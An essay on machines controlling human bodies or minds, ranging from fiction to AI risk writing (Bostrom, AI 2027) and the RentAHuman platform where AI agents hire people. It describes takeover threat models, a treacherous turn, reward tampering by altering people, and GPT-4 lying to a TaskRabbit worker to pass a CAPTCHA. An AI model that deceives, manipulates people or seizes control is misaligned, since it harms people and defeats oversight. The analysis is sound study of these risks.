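# Machines taking control of human bodies or minds, in fiction and in writing about AI risk

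## What it means for a machine to control a person

Science fiction often depicts machines taking control of human bodies or minds, and people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the idea. The fiction includes robots that enslave their makers, implants that control the people who have them, and simulated worlds that pass for the real one. Writers on AI risk have adopted some of these scenarios, rejected others and added a few less dramatic ones, such as people gradually coming to rely on machines without ever resisting. The stories are good evidence of what people have feared and argued about, but not of what will happen.

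To control a person is to have the power to determine what that person does, perceives or wants, whether or not the person agrees. Control is stronger than influence. Advertisements and friends' advice influence what people do, but people often ignore them. One rough test for control is whether the outcome would have been the same if the person had objected. The test doesn't settle every case. If a chatbot talked 99 out of 100 users into a purchase, it would be hard to say whether it had controlled them or only influenced them.

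Control can be benign and even welcome, as when a surgical patient agrees to let a ventilator do the breathing. Seizure is the narrower case of taking control without consent by acting directly on the body or brain. Blackmail is not seizure, because the victim still makes the decision, and neither is dependence on a machine that people chose to buy. A hacker who hijacks a brain implant controls the patient through a machine, whereas the machine itself is in control only if its own processing determines the outcome and no human is steering. Fiction often blurs this distinction. In the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Prisoners of Power*, rays alter the minds of a whole population, but a government runs the transmitters.

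### What there is to control

A machine could take hold of a person at five points: movement, perception, belief, desire, and the practical ability to refuse.

A machine can control a person's movement, perception, beliefs, desires or ability to refuse. Control of movement is the plainest kind. In *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings, fit their captives with implants that make their bodies work for the collective. The standard example for perception is *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines feed a simulated city to the brains of people lying in pods. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot manipulates a young programmer's beliefs by convincing him of its affection, and he helps it escape. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to keep people from harm change people's desires, using medical treatment to make the discontented happy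 with a life of doing nothing. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer in command of nuclear missiles takes away people's ability to refuse without controlling their limbs, senses or opinions.

These are worth distinguishing because control of one leaves the others more or less intact. Someone whose arm moves against their will knows it and still wants the arm to stop. Someone in a perfect simulation moves freely and may reason very well, but from false evidence. A false belief can be corrected as long as the person's senses are sound and somebody is willing to tell them the truth. But if a machine has changed what a person wants, the person will agree with the result because the machine produced that agreement. The definition of control includes the words "whether or not the person agrees" because asking the person can't settle whether they are being controlled in this way.

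The targets also differ in what a machine would need to reach them. A machine would need some physical access to nerves, muscles or sense organs to move a limb or replace what someone sees, but it may need only words to change a belief. It could remove someone's ability to refuse without any access to the person if it controlled something they cannot do without, such as food, money or safety from attack.

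Stories about most of these targets are much older than computers. Many cultures have told of spirits that enter a person and govern what the person says and does. Twentieth-century science fiction replaced the spirit with an alien invader, which in Western fiction of the Cold War often stood for communism. In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), slugs from Saturn's moon Titan take over human bodies and know everything their hosts know. In the film *Invaders from Mars* (1953), the Martians control people with a crystal at the base of the skull. The crystal is already a device, close to the brain implant in Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972).

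In machine stories, as in the older stories of possession, a second will works inside a body that friends and family still recognise. Both also raise the question of consent. In the *Stargate* television series the Goa'uld take human hosts by force, while the Tok'ra, who belong to the same species, share a body only with a willing host. Much of the argument about joining people to machines is about the same difference between force and consent. Machine stories also inherited the assumption that the controller wants a host, which is probably less useful. A possessing spirit wants one more or less by definition, but a machine pursuing its own goal may have no use for human bodies.

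### One person and a whole society

An AI takeover differs from machine control of a person. In a takeover, AI systems gain the power to override human decisions across a society. They could do that without controlling anyone's body or mind, for example by running the power grid, the banks and the weapons. Conversely, a machine could control one patient through an implant while society continued to govern itself.

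Control over individuals could still help a system gain control over a society, and vice versa. An AI system with no hands and no legal standing would need people to open doors, sign orders and build things, so controlling a few well-placed people (an engineer with the right passwords, say, or a head of state) might be enough to begin a takeover. A system that already governed could use its power to control individuals, by making the consequences of refusal too severe or by requiring everyone to wear a device that few would otherwise accept. It is less clear that it would do so, since taking over people's nervous systems one at a time seems like a lot of work for little gain once a system controls what they depend on.

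### Interfaces, merging, uploading and enfeeblement

Many of the scenarios rely on a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. A BCI can read, write, or do both. Reading means recording brain signals, for example so that a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Writing means stimulating the brain to change movement, sensation or mood. A machine can take control of a person through the brain only if the device writes, although recordings from a device that only reads might help somebody persuade or blackmail the wearer.

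Merging means joining human and machine intelligence so closely that they act as one, usually through a BCI. Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer, and the engineering programme that pursues it is called whole brain emulation. *Feasible Mind Uploading* describes the aim as making individual minds independent of any single substrate, the physical material a mind runs on, which so far has been brain tissue. Merging and uploading are closely related. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) describes uploading as completing the step-by-step conversion of the human body into a machine, though he questions the philosophical assumptions behind it. Stephen Cave (2020), in *AI: Artificial Immortality and Narratives of Mind Uploading*, finds two main accounts of how AI might defeat death, by turning people into cyborgs or by uploading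 them.

Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge or will because machines do the work. It can happen without a device in the body and without anyone intending it. Enfeeblement alone is not control, since a driver who can no longer find the way without a phone can still decide whether and where to go. It leads to control when people can no longer manage without the machine and its outputs determine what they do.

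### Cave and Dihal's survey of hopes and fears

Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI together at the University of Cambridge, sorted this material into categories that other researchers have since used. Their *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works. According to Sarah Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024), the works come from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and include the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that is still in print or considered classic, and nonfiction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Cave and Dihal then checked their categories against histories of much earlier ideas about such machines, including a study of medieval robots. Because the sample reflects the tastes of large audiences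 in the English-speaking West, the categories may not fit other works well.

They sorted what they found into four hopes and matched each with a fear. Immortality, the hope for a much longer life, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity. Ease, the hope for a life free of work, goes with obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant. Gratification, the hope that AI can fulfil people's desires, goes with alienation, the fear that people will become redundant to each other. Dominance, the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, goes with uprising, the fear that the AI will turn on those owners.

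Each hope for AI is paired with a fear, and the conditions that would fulfil the hope also make the fear possible. Which one comes about depends on whether people keep control of the machine. A soldier that never tires, for example, is a comfort only while it takes orders. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal argued that people's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities, which would also give the machines the autonomy to let people down. Cave and Dihal (2018) traced the problem in an earlier essay, *The automaton chronicles*, to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

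Some independent evidence supports giving control this role. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles that found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring theme in films about AI. Discussion at the workshops also suggested that how much control people thought they had over the technology largely determined whether they saw it as good or bad.

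All of this concerns human control over machines, but losing control of a machine is different from coming under its control. A car with failed brakes, for example, is out of control but doesn't control anyone. The four pairs therefore fit the forms of control over persons only roughly. The table matches them up and adds results from *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), which surveyed an online panel of 1,078 people in the UK about the four fears. "Concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited).

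| Hope | Fear | Nearest form of control | Had heard of the fear | Concerned by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Inhumanity | Merging and mind uploading | 13% | 38% |
| Ease | Obsolescence | Dependence, through lost skills | 55% | 51% |
| Gratification | Alienation | Dependence, through desire | 20% | 51% |
| Dominance | Uprising | Seizure, or an AI takeover | 44% | 45% |

Uploading belongs with immortality because a mind that has left its body might live on indefinitely, and with inhumanity because it is doubtful whether the result would still be the same person, or a person at all. Merging raises the same doubt. Adams, Rottinghaus and Wallace (2016) read *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as warnings that people who merge with machines and escape death stop being truly human. Dependence takes up two rows because people can come to rely on machines both for work they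 have forgotten how to do and for company they have come to prefer. Uprising and seizure are the loosest match, since a machine revolt may simply kill people without controlling them. Persuasion has no row, although a machine that could deceive its owners might bring about any of the four fears. A story can also belong in more than one row. Baker finds all four fears in both *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*, which suggests that the categories are more useful for naming themes than for sorting works.

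Dependence appeared to worry people in the poll somewhat more than revolt did, but the wording of the questions makes that hard to rely on. The statement for obsolescence combined over-reliance on machines with the replacement of people in jobs, relationships and socialising, and Cave and colleagues acknowledge that it overlapped with the one for alienation. The statement for uprising was only that computers might become more powerful than us, and did not mention a revolt or anyone's body or brain. The result for gratification is harder to attribute to wording. That statement described AI as a perfect friend, always there to listen, yet 30% of respondents were concerned by it and only 11% excited. Many of them evidently saw something to fear in this hope without being prompted. The poll predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so few respondents can have had a long conversation with a machine.

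Writers on the subject hold six main views. One is that machines would take bodies and minds by force, as the spirits and aliens of older stories did. Another is that machines would not need force, because they could persuade or pay people to do things for them. Some technologists hold that people should merge with machines to avoid being ruled by them. Others think people should escape that rule by moving their minds into computers. Those who worry about enfeeblement expect people to hand over control by coming to depend on machines, without machines seizing it. Some critics, including some who take AI risk very seriously, think these stories are a poor guide to it.

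## The view that machines would take bodies and minds by force

A story in which machines seize people has to give the machines a motive, because people need food and sleep and tend to fight back. Simple arithmetic rules out some of these motives, but others are close to arguments that AI researchers have since made seriously.

### Conversion, absorption and torment

The Cybermen first appeared in *The Tenth Planet*, a *Doctor Who* serial that the BBC broadcast in October 1966. They began as humans on Mondas, Earth's lost twin planet, who replaced their organs and limbs with mechanical parts and got rid of their emotions, which they consider a weakness. Kit Pedler, the University of London academic who created them with the script editor Gerry Davis, worried about "spare-part surgery" and wondered whether a person rebuilt this way would keep a soul. In the first serial, the Cybermen propose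 to take people back to Mondas and turn them into Cybermen. In many later stories, they convert people by force, and painfully, to increase their numbers.

This motive makes sense, because a species that makes new members only out of existing people will always need more people. But the Cybermen have that need only because they are still partly human, and a machine that a factory could build from scratch would not have it. Marc Platt's audio drama *Spare Parts* (2002) gives conversion a medical origin by setting the story in a freezing city where only implants keep the population alive.

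The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek* in 1989, absorb people into a collective mind. At first they care more about technology than about people. Then, in "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), they abduct the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard, operate on him and turn him into a spokesman called Locutus. They gain his knowledge of the fleet's strengths and tactics, and a single Borg ship destroys the fleet. In the film *First Contact* (1996), the process is faster and relies mostly on microscopic machines injected into the blood. The Borg say they are seeking perfection by adding what is distinctive about other species to themselves, and they ignore species that have nothing to offer. Their motive is mostly to gain information and abilities, which is one of the better motives in the genre because a captured officer has useful knowledge. It explains why they would take what Picard knows, but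 it is less clear why they would keep his body alive afterward.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a machine called AM acts from the simplest motive, hatred. AM is a merger of three supercomputers that the American, Soviet and Chinese militaries built to run a world war. It has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive indefinitely in an underground labyrinth to torment them. It makes them eat worms and flee from monsters, and it mangles their bodies. It rarely controls their movements directly, because it controls their surroundings and whether they can die. When the narrator, Ted, brings about the deaths of the other four as a mercy, AM turns him into a shapeless blob that cannot harm itself and alters his sense of time to make the suffering worse. AM hates people because they gave it a mind but almost nothing to do with it except wage war. That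 is a very human grudge, and anyone treating the story as a forecast would have to explain how a machine would develop it.

### The energy farm in *The Matrix*

The captives in *The Matrix* don't know that they are lying in pods. The machines mostly control only what people perceive, but Agents, the programs that police the simulation, can also take over the simulated body of anyone still plugged in. In the sequels, one Agent, Smith, copies himself into the mind of a man called Bane and controls Bane's real body. Some people reject the simulation (though one escapee asks to go back), so the machines tolerate a city of escapees and destroy it every so often.

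The film explains that the machines use people to produce electricity. People blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines turned to body heat. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, which averages about 97 watts, roughly the power of an old incandescent light bulb. If the person lies still, nearly all of that energy leaves the body as heat.

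An engine can turn body heat into work only as the heat flows from something warm to something cooler, and it can convert at most a share of 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with both temperatures in kelvin. For a body at 37°C (310 K) in surroundings at 20°C (293 K), the limit is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%. A perfect engine would therefore get about 5 watts from each person. A power station that burned the same food at 40% efficiency would produce about 39 watts, roughly seven times as much. A farm with a billion people in it would deliver about 5 gigawatts, the output of a few large nuclear plants, and would consume 97 gigawatts of food energy.

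Colder surroundings would raise the limit, and a planet without sunlight would be cold. At −50°C the limit would be about 28%, or 27 watts a person. But no temperature would let the farm produce as much energy as it uses, because the heat that leaves a body cannot exceed the energy in the food, and the machines also have to run the pods and the simulation. They also could not grow the food without light. In the film they feed the dead to the living, but a corpse holds perhaps two months' food for one person, so keeping each person alive would require another death every two months or so. The script also mentions that the machines have a form of fusion, in which case they would not need people.

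Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath", written for the film's website, has the machines use human brains as processors. This is a better idea, since a brain does a great deal of computing on about 20 watts, but neurons are slow. In a 2015 TED talk, transcribed by Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor runs at billions of cycles a second. Machines that could simulate a city for everyone alive would presumably have found faster hardware than human brains.

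### Implants that take over movement and will

Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade* (2018) is closer to a plain hijacking. An attack kills mechanic Grey Trace's wife and leaves him paralysed. An inventor offers him STEM, a chip in the spine that carries signals from his brain to his limbs. STEM can also talk to him and, with his permission, move his body by itself, which makes him a very efficient fighter. (Real devices can move a limb by stimulating nerves or muscles, but nowhere near this well.) A hacker then removes the lock that made permission necessary. STEM turns out to have been controlling the inventor all along, and to have arranged the attack because it wanted a human body. It takes sole control of Grey's body by driving his mind into a dream in which his wife is still alive.

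Grey agreed to the implant and even to the first takeovers, but that consent did not protect him later. STEM also has a more practical motive than most machines in fiction, because it is a chip without limbs and a body would let it move around unnoticed. Any body would serve that purpose, including a robot's, but in the film STEM takes a human one because it would like to be human.

In the third season of the television series *The 100* (2016), people swallow a chip that lets an AI called A.L.I.E. see through their eyes and operate their bodies. The chip also removes painful memories and takes them into a virtual City of Light, where they feel no pain. People have to swallow it themselves, so when they refuse, A.L.I.E. tortures them or threatens somebody they love until they give in. A.L.I.E. does this because its creator told it to make life better, not because it has a grudge against people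 or needs their body heat. It had earlier concluded that there were too many people, and it launched the nuclear missiles that killed most of them. Now it expects another disaster and wants to get the survivors' minds into the City of Light first. Of the motives in these stories, a duty to look after people's welfare is the only one that writers on AI risk have discussed at length.

### Why a goal about people is a reason to change them

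In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, which means that a machine achieves its goal as literally stated but in a way its makers would hate. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for a reading group on the book, traces the idea to genies and King Midas, and finds it applied to AI by 1947, in "With Folded Hands". The comparison with genies is slightly off, as one reader commented under the notes, because a genie twists the wish on purpose to teach somebody a lesson, whereas the machine only pursues its goal as stated.

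Bostrom's best-known example starts with a machine whose goal is to make people smile. John Danaher, who went through the argument step by step for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), suggests that the programmers would be picturing jokes. The machine might instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it could put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres and leave them running. Each new rule blocks only one method, so the programmers have to think of all the others in advance.

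Suppose a machine is scored on the number of seconds per day that a person spends smiling. A hundred good jokes that each produce a five-second smile would score 500. Freezing the person's face in a smile would score 86,400, more than 170 times as much, even if the person found nothing funny. A weak machine would tell jokes because it could do nothing else, and its makers would be pleased with it. Once the machine was capable enough, the same goal would lead it to freeze the face, so good behaviour early on is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

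This view rests on the fact that people are part of the world the machine acts on. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for helping a person and then performs brain surgery on them so that they keep rewarding it whether it helps or not. The example partly corrects Hibbard's own 2001 proposal that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and take that as its reward. He later recognised that this could lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. A machine can increase its reward by improving people's circumstances or by changing the people, and the reward itself gives it no reason to prefer improving their circumstances.

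A machine that changes a person's behaviour may be unable to tell from that behaviour whether it has overridden the person's values or changed them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a person by a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is a reward function, which scores how much the person values each outcome, and *p* is a planner, the possibly irrational process that turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. The formalism models interference as a switch in the state of the world. When the switch is at 0, the person behaves normally. When it is at 1, after propaganda, drug injections or coercive brain surgery, the person acts to maximise some other reward function, *R*ᵃ. This behaviour could mean that the person still values what *R* describes and the machine has overridden those values, or that the person now wants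 what *R*ᵃ describes. A mild version of the problem already exists in systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the products.

One of two common replies is that a machine clever enough to rewire a brain would surely know that nobody meant it to do that. Bostrom agrees that it might know, but its goal would still be to make people happy, and it would treat the programmers' intentions only as useful information. It could use that information to behave as they hoped until it was too strong for them to stop, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

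The other reply is to write a better goal. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) considers PERMA, a psychological account of well-being that covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as pleasant feelings. A person with a paralysed grin would score badly on it. But richer goals can misfire too. In one of the paper's examples, a machine told to make all people flourish kills everyone, which logically meets the goal because nobody is left who isn't flourishing. The paper attributes the problem to scoring future states from a detached standpoint, which ignores how people feel now about what the machine would do to them. Nearly everyone alive would object to the electrodes, but the score leaves that objection out. Hibbard's own remedy tries to include it by having a model of the person, fixed at one point in time, explore and judge a simulation of the later world. Changing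 the real person afterwards would then gain the machine nothing. This seems right in principle, though it depends on a very good model of the person.

A more basic doubt is whether anyone would build such a machine. Danaher's piece for IEET mentions Richard Loosemore's criticism that the problem assumes a style of AI that developers need not adopt. That criticism has held up fairly well. Developers train modern chatbots on enormous amounts of text and then on examples and ratings of good behaviour, rather than giving them a one-line goal, and these chatbots can explain why a frozen face isn't happiness. Bostrom himself called the electrodes and grins "cartoon examples" in the TED talk.

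*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has a version that fits today's methods better. In it, developers write a long document of rules and principles and train the AI to follow it, but they can't check whether the training worked. The training does instil some drives, such as one to present its results in the best possible light. In the "race" ending, one of two, nobody slows development down, and AI systems gradually gain control and then kill almost everyone. By 2035 laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. Bioengineered human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, sit among them in something like an office, where they look at readouts all day and approve enthusiastically of everything. They are there because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

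This is the smile example with approval in place of smiles, since an AI that learned to value approval would have much the same reason to prefer creatures that always give it. However, the AI in the scenario made these creatures itself rather than capturing and altering people, whom it no longer needed. The scenario was written as a best guess at one possible future, and a note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was only its writers' single most likely year for human-level AI. The office creatures are one detail near the end, and a reader could reject them without rejecting the rest.

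### Whether a capable machine would want bodies

A machine with a goal about people would not always need to take over their bodies. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that a machine with the goal of creating as many smiling humans as possible might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. In an example from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a machine with the goal of maximising happiness might destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts because that would be more efficient. A machine might also ignore people and set its own reward signal to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. It would need living bodies only if its goal specifically required them, and even then it might grow new ones instead of taking over existing ones.

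Bostrom also worries about "mind crime", in which an AI simulates people in enough detail that they can suffer. The AI might create these simulations to study human psychology and then delete them, or it might use them for blackmail. Although it involves no physical bodies, this is probably the closest that writing about AI risk comes to AM's labyrinth.

Most writers on AI risk expect a dangerous machine to be indifferent to people, not to have goals of this kind. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the standard statement of that view in 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his exchange with a teacher who asked how to handle what he called "The Terminator Conversation", in which students assume that the danger is evil machines. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project,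 who doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill if it is in the project's area. The passage also appears almost word for word in his last book, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

When asked in the same session why a machine would have any drive to survive, Hawking cited Steve Omohundro's argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal. A machine whose goal had nothing to do with people could therefore still take the resources they live on. On this view, people matter to the machine because they use land and energy and might interfere, and neither is a reason to control their minds.

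A machine that expects people to interfere with it has a reason to act against them, and it could hold them captive. *Extinction Risks from AI* argues that killing people may be the most efficient way to stop them resisting, much as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. To prefer captivity, the machine would have to place some value on the prisoners, which would mean its makers had already succeeded in giving it some human values. The race ending follows the same reasoning. The AI finds the remaining people an obstacle to its building programme, so it releases biological weapons and has drones hunt down the survivors. Robots then scan the dead people's brains and store the copies for study or possible revival, which gives the AI roughly what the Borg wanted from Picard without keeping anyone captive.

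The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, thinks even this gives machines too much ambition. He argues that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. This clearly applies to AM, since the story depends on the machine's rage. It is a weaker objection to Hawking, who also warned against assuming that machines have the goals of evolved creatures. His argument requires only that a machine very competently pursue some goal that takes a lot of resources. The real disagreement is over whether AI systems will have goals like that.

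Fiction and risk writing also order events differently. A.L.I.E. takes bodies to gain power. In Bostrom's examples, the machine takes control of the world first and puts electrodes in people's faces afterwards, because otherwise people would switch it off. He argues that a superintelligent machine would anticipate the off switch, as people anticipate threats from less intelligent animals, and that people might by then depend on the system too much to shut it down. If this is right, people would already have lost by the time a machine put electrodes in their faces.

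There is one decent argument that bodies would matter earlier. Software can't lay concrete or repair a power line, and while robots are scarce, human hands are the only ones available in large numbers. If a machine killed everyone during that period, its own hardware would soon fail. *AI 2027* includes such a period. In 2028 its AI has new factories built very quickly, instructing human workers in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the factories produce a million robots a month. The world has more than three billion workers, so even if that output doubled every year, robots would take seven or eight years to outnumber them. But not every worker would need replacing, and the AI in the story doesn't wait that long.

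A machine might well have a use for human bodies for some years, but its reason for seizing them is much less clear. Implants would require surgery on each worker, and any hospital that started fitting them to unwilling builders would attract attention. The machine could instead give instructions by phone, which costs a few hundred dollars and which most builders already have. In *AI 2027*, workers take the jobs because the pay is extraordinary, and they follow the machine's instructions in every detail.

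## The view that machines would direct people through persuasion and pay

The builders in *AI 2027* fit a second view, that a system can get people to act for it by talking to them, paying them and giving them orders, without controlling their nervous systems. Most adults already spend their working days doing what someone else has asked, often without knowing exactly why. To get something moved, built or signed, a machine would need a way to send messages, some money and a person willing to do the job.

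In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take over. A system with this skill could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it and persuade governments to adopt policies that suited it. Bostrom also repeats a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine orders materials from commercial laboratories and then pays, blackmails or fools one person into combining them.

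A small example of a machine persuading a person to act for it comes from a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Before the model's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gave it a task that required getting past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers operated the browser for the model, so the test mostly showed that it could come up with a useful lie.

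The argument depends on how many people a machine could ask, as well as how persuasive it is. Suppose only one person in a hundred would agree to some request. A machine that asked 300 people would have about a 95% chance of at least one yes, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A human recruiter could also ask 300 people, but not all at once. Asking more people also raises the risk of being reported. If another person in a hundred would report the request to the police, and the machine asked people one at a time, it would have an even chance of reaching an informer before a volunteer. Its chances improve if the request looks harmless, for example because the job has been divided into parts so small that nobody has a reason to object.

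### Hiring people through RentAHuman

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where these agents can hire people for physical tasks. Its slogan was "Robots need your body". Alexander Liteplo, one of its two developers, said the site took a day and a half to build with an AI writing the code, according to CNEWS's *Les robots ont besoin de votre corps* (2026).

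On RentAHuman, people who want work create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A human can post a task on the website, and an AI agent can post one through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. Each post describes the task and gives the place, the budget and the proof required, such as a photograph. People then apply, or the agent searches the profiles and picks someone. The platform holds the money in escrow until the poster checks the proof and approves the work, according to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*. An agent can handle most of this alone, but Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, notes that the platform's documentation also allows for a person to supervise and approve payments.

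The first jobs were small and rather odd. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists offers of $100 for going to a crowded place and holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". Wilkins's *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* describes a more practical job, collecting a parcel from a San Francisco post office for $40, which had 30 applicants but was still open after two days.

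People far outnumbered agents from the start. Financial Express reported 164,457 listed people and 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent. Wilkins reported in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* that within about a week, people looking for work had filled the job board with advertisements for themselves, one of which read, "I do anything."

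Two later studies examined who was posting. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. In October, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reported that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had analysed 779 listings.

| Date in 2026 | People listed, by the platform's count | Hiring side | Source |
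|---|---|---|---|
| Launch week, February | 73,000 | A few dozen listings | Wilkins |
| Early February | 164,457 | 81 agents posting jobs | Financial Express |
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 listings, 99 of them posted through software | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| October | Over 750,000 | 779 listings, 72 of them labelled as posted by agents | Parolari; iProfesional |
| Undated | 787,000 | No figure given | RentAHuman |

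In its launch week, the platform claimed to have 73,000 people, but Wilkins could see only 83 profiles. It also advertised more than 11,000 "bounties", its word for paid tasks, when it had a few hundred listings at most. Mehta and Deshkumar think the 11,000 figure counted individual openings, so one listing seeking 500 people to follow a social media account would count 500 times.

It is also hard to tell how many of the posters were machines. About a third of the February listings came through the programming interface or MCP, but a person can use either. In October, 87% of listings were labelled as posted by a human and only 9% as posted by an agent. These labels are also weak evidence, because 300 of the 303 February listings were labelled "human", including every one that came through software. A worker therefore cannot tell from the label whether the employer is a person or a program.

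Some accounts did look automated. Mehta and Deshkumar found one that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and a system that had people make phone calls and send the results to an address where software would read them. An agent called Clawdia posted a request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Other listings were for help with fraud or impersonation. But posters had filled very few of the places on offer, and some may have got work without paying for it. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid.

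Other people who tried the site had similar results. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, offered to work for $5 an hour and had earned nothing after two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, the agent sent ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. The four workers whom the Spanish newspaper *El País* interviewed in October had never had a job from an AI. In *Hire a human*, the newspaper's reporter, Pérez Colomé (2026), called the platform's success symbolic for now.

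The AI agents that did hire people often turned out to have human help. Futurism's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* describes an agent named Lobsty Klawfman, which hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea and scolded him for sending photographs instead of video. The agent could not view photographs or video, so its anonymous operators had to describe them to it. It announced that it had released the $270 payment, but the man complained that he hadn't received it.

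Chris Benner, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told reporters that the idea of AI bosses is largely a fantasy, because the agents follow human instructions and their owners pay the bills. This seems right about nearly everything on the site so far. The company describes its business more ambitiously in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, mentioning a laundromat managed by an AI, but also a lot of data collection for AI and robotics firms, which are ordinary customers. Benner's point is weaker against the claim that machines *could* direct people this way, because an owner can give an agent a broad goal and a budget and let it decide whom to hire and for what. The owner's instructions then no longer determine what the worker does.

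The site does show that machines could find enough willing workers. It has hundreds of thousands of worker profiles, and some people will do a job without knowing why. In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, although the listing gave no purpose. The site lacks agents with enough money and enough useful ways to spend it, but that could change much faster than people's willingness to work.

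### When a hired person does harm

If an AI agent hires someone who then does harm, a court may have trouble finding anyone to convict. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines this problem mostly under English law, where a serious crime usually requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. A hired person may perform the act without knowing what it is part of. The law calls such a person an innocent agent and holds whoever arranged the crime responsible. In the standard old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

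An AI system in Saunders's position poses a problem because software is not a legal person and, in law, has no mind that could be guilty. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make a lot of money. The agent then sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers are liable only if they knew enough about what they were doing. The scheme has victims, but possibly nobody is guilty. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap.

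A user who deliberately orders a crime is a much easier case, because the user intended it and is liable in the usual way. But the user might escape liability if the agent commits a different crime that the user could not have foreseen. Workers who suspect wrongdoing and deliberately avoid asking about it may also be liable, since courts can treat wilful ignorance as a guilty state of mind.

Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability, which requires no proof of intent. It would apply to users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, and to developers for harm to the public at large. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence. Krook considers punishing the AI itself impractical.

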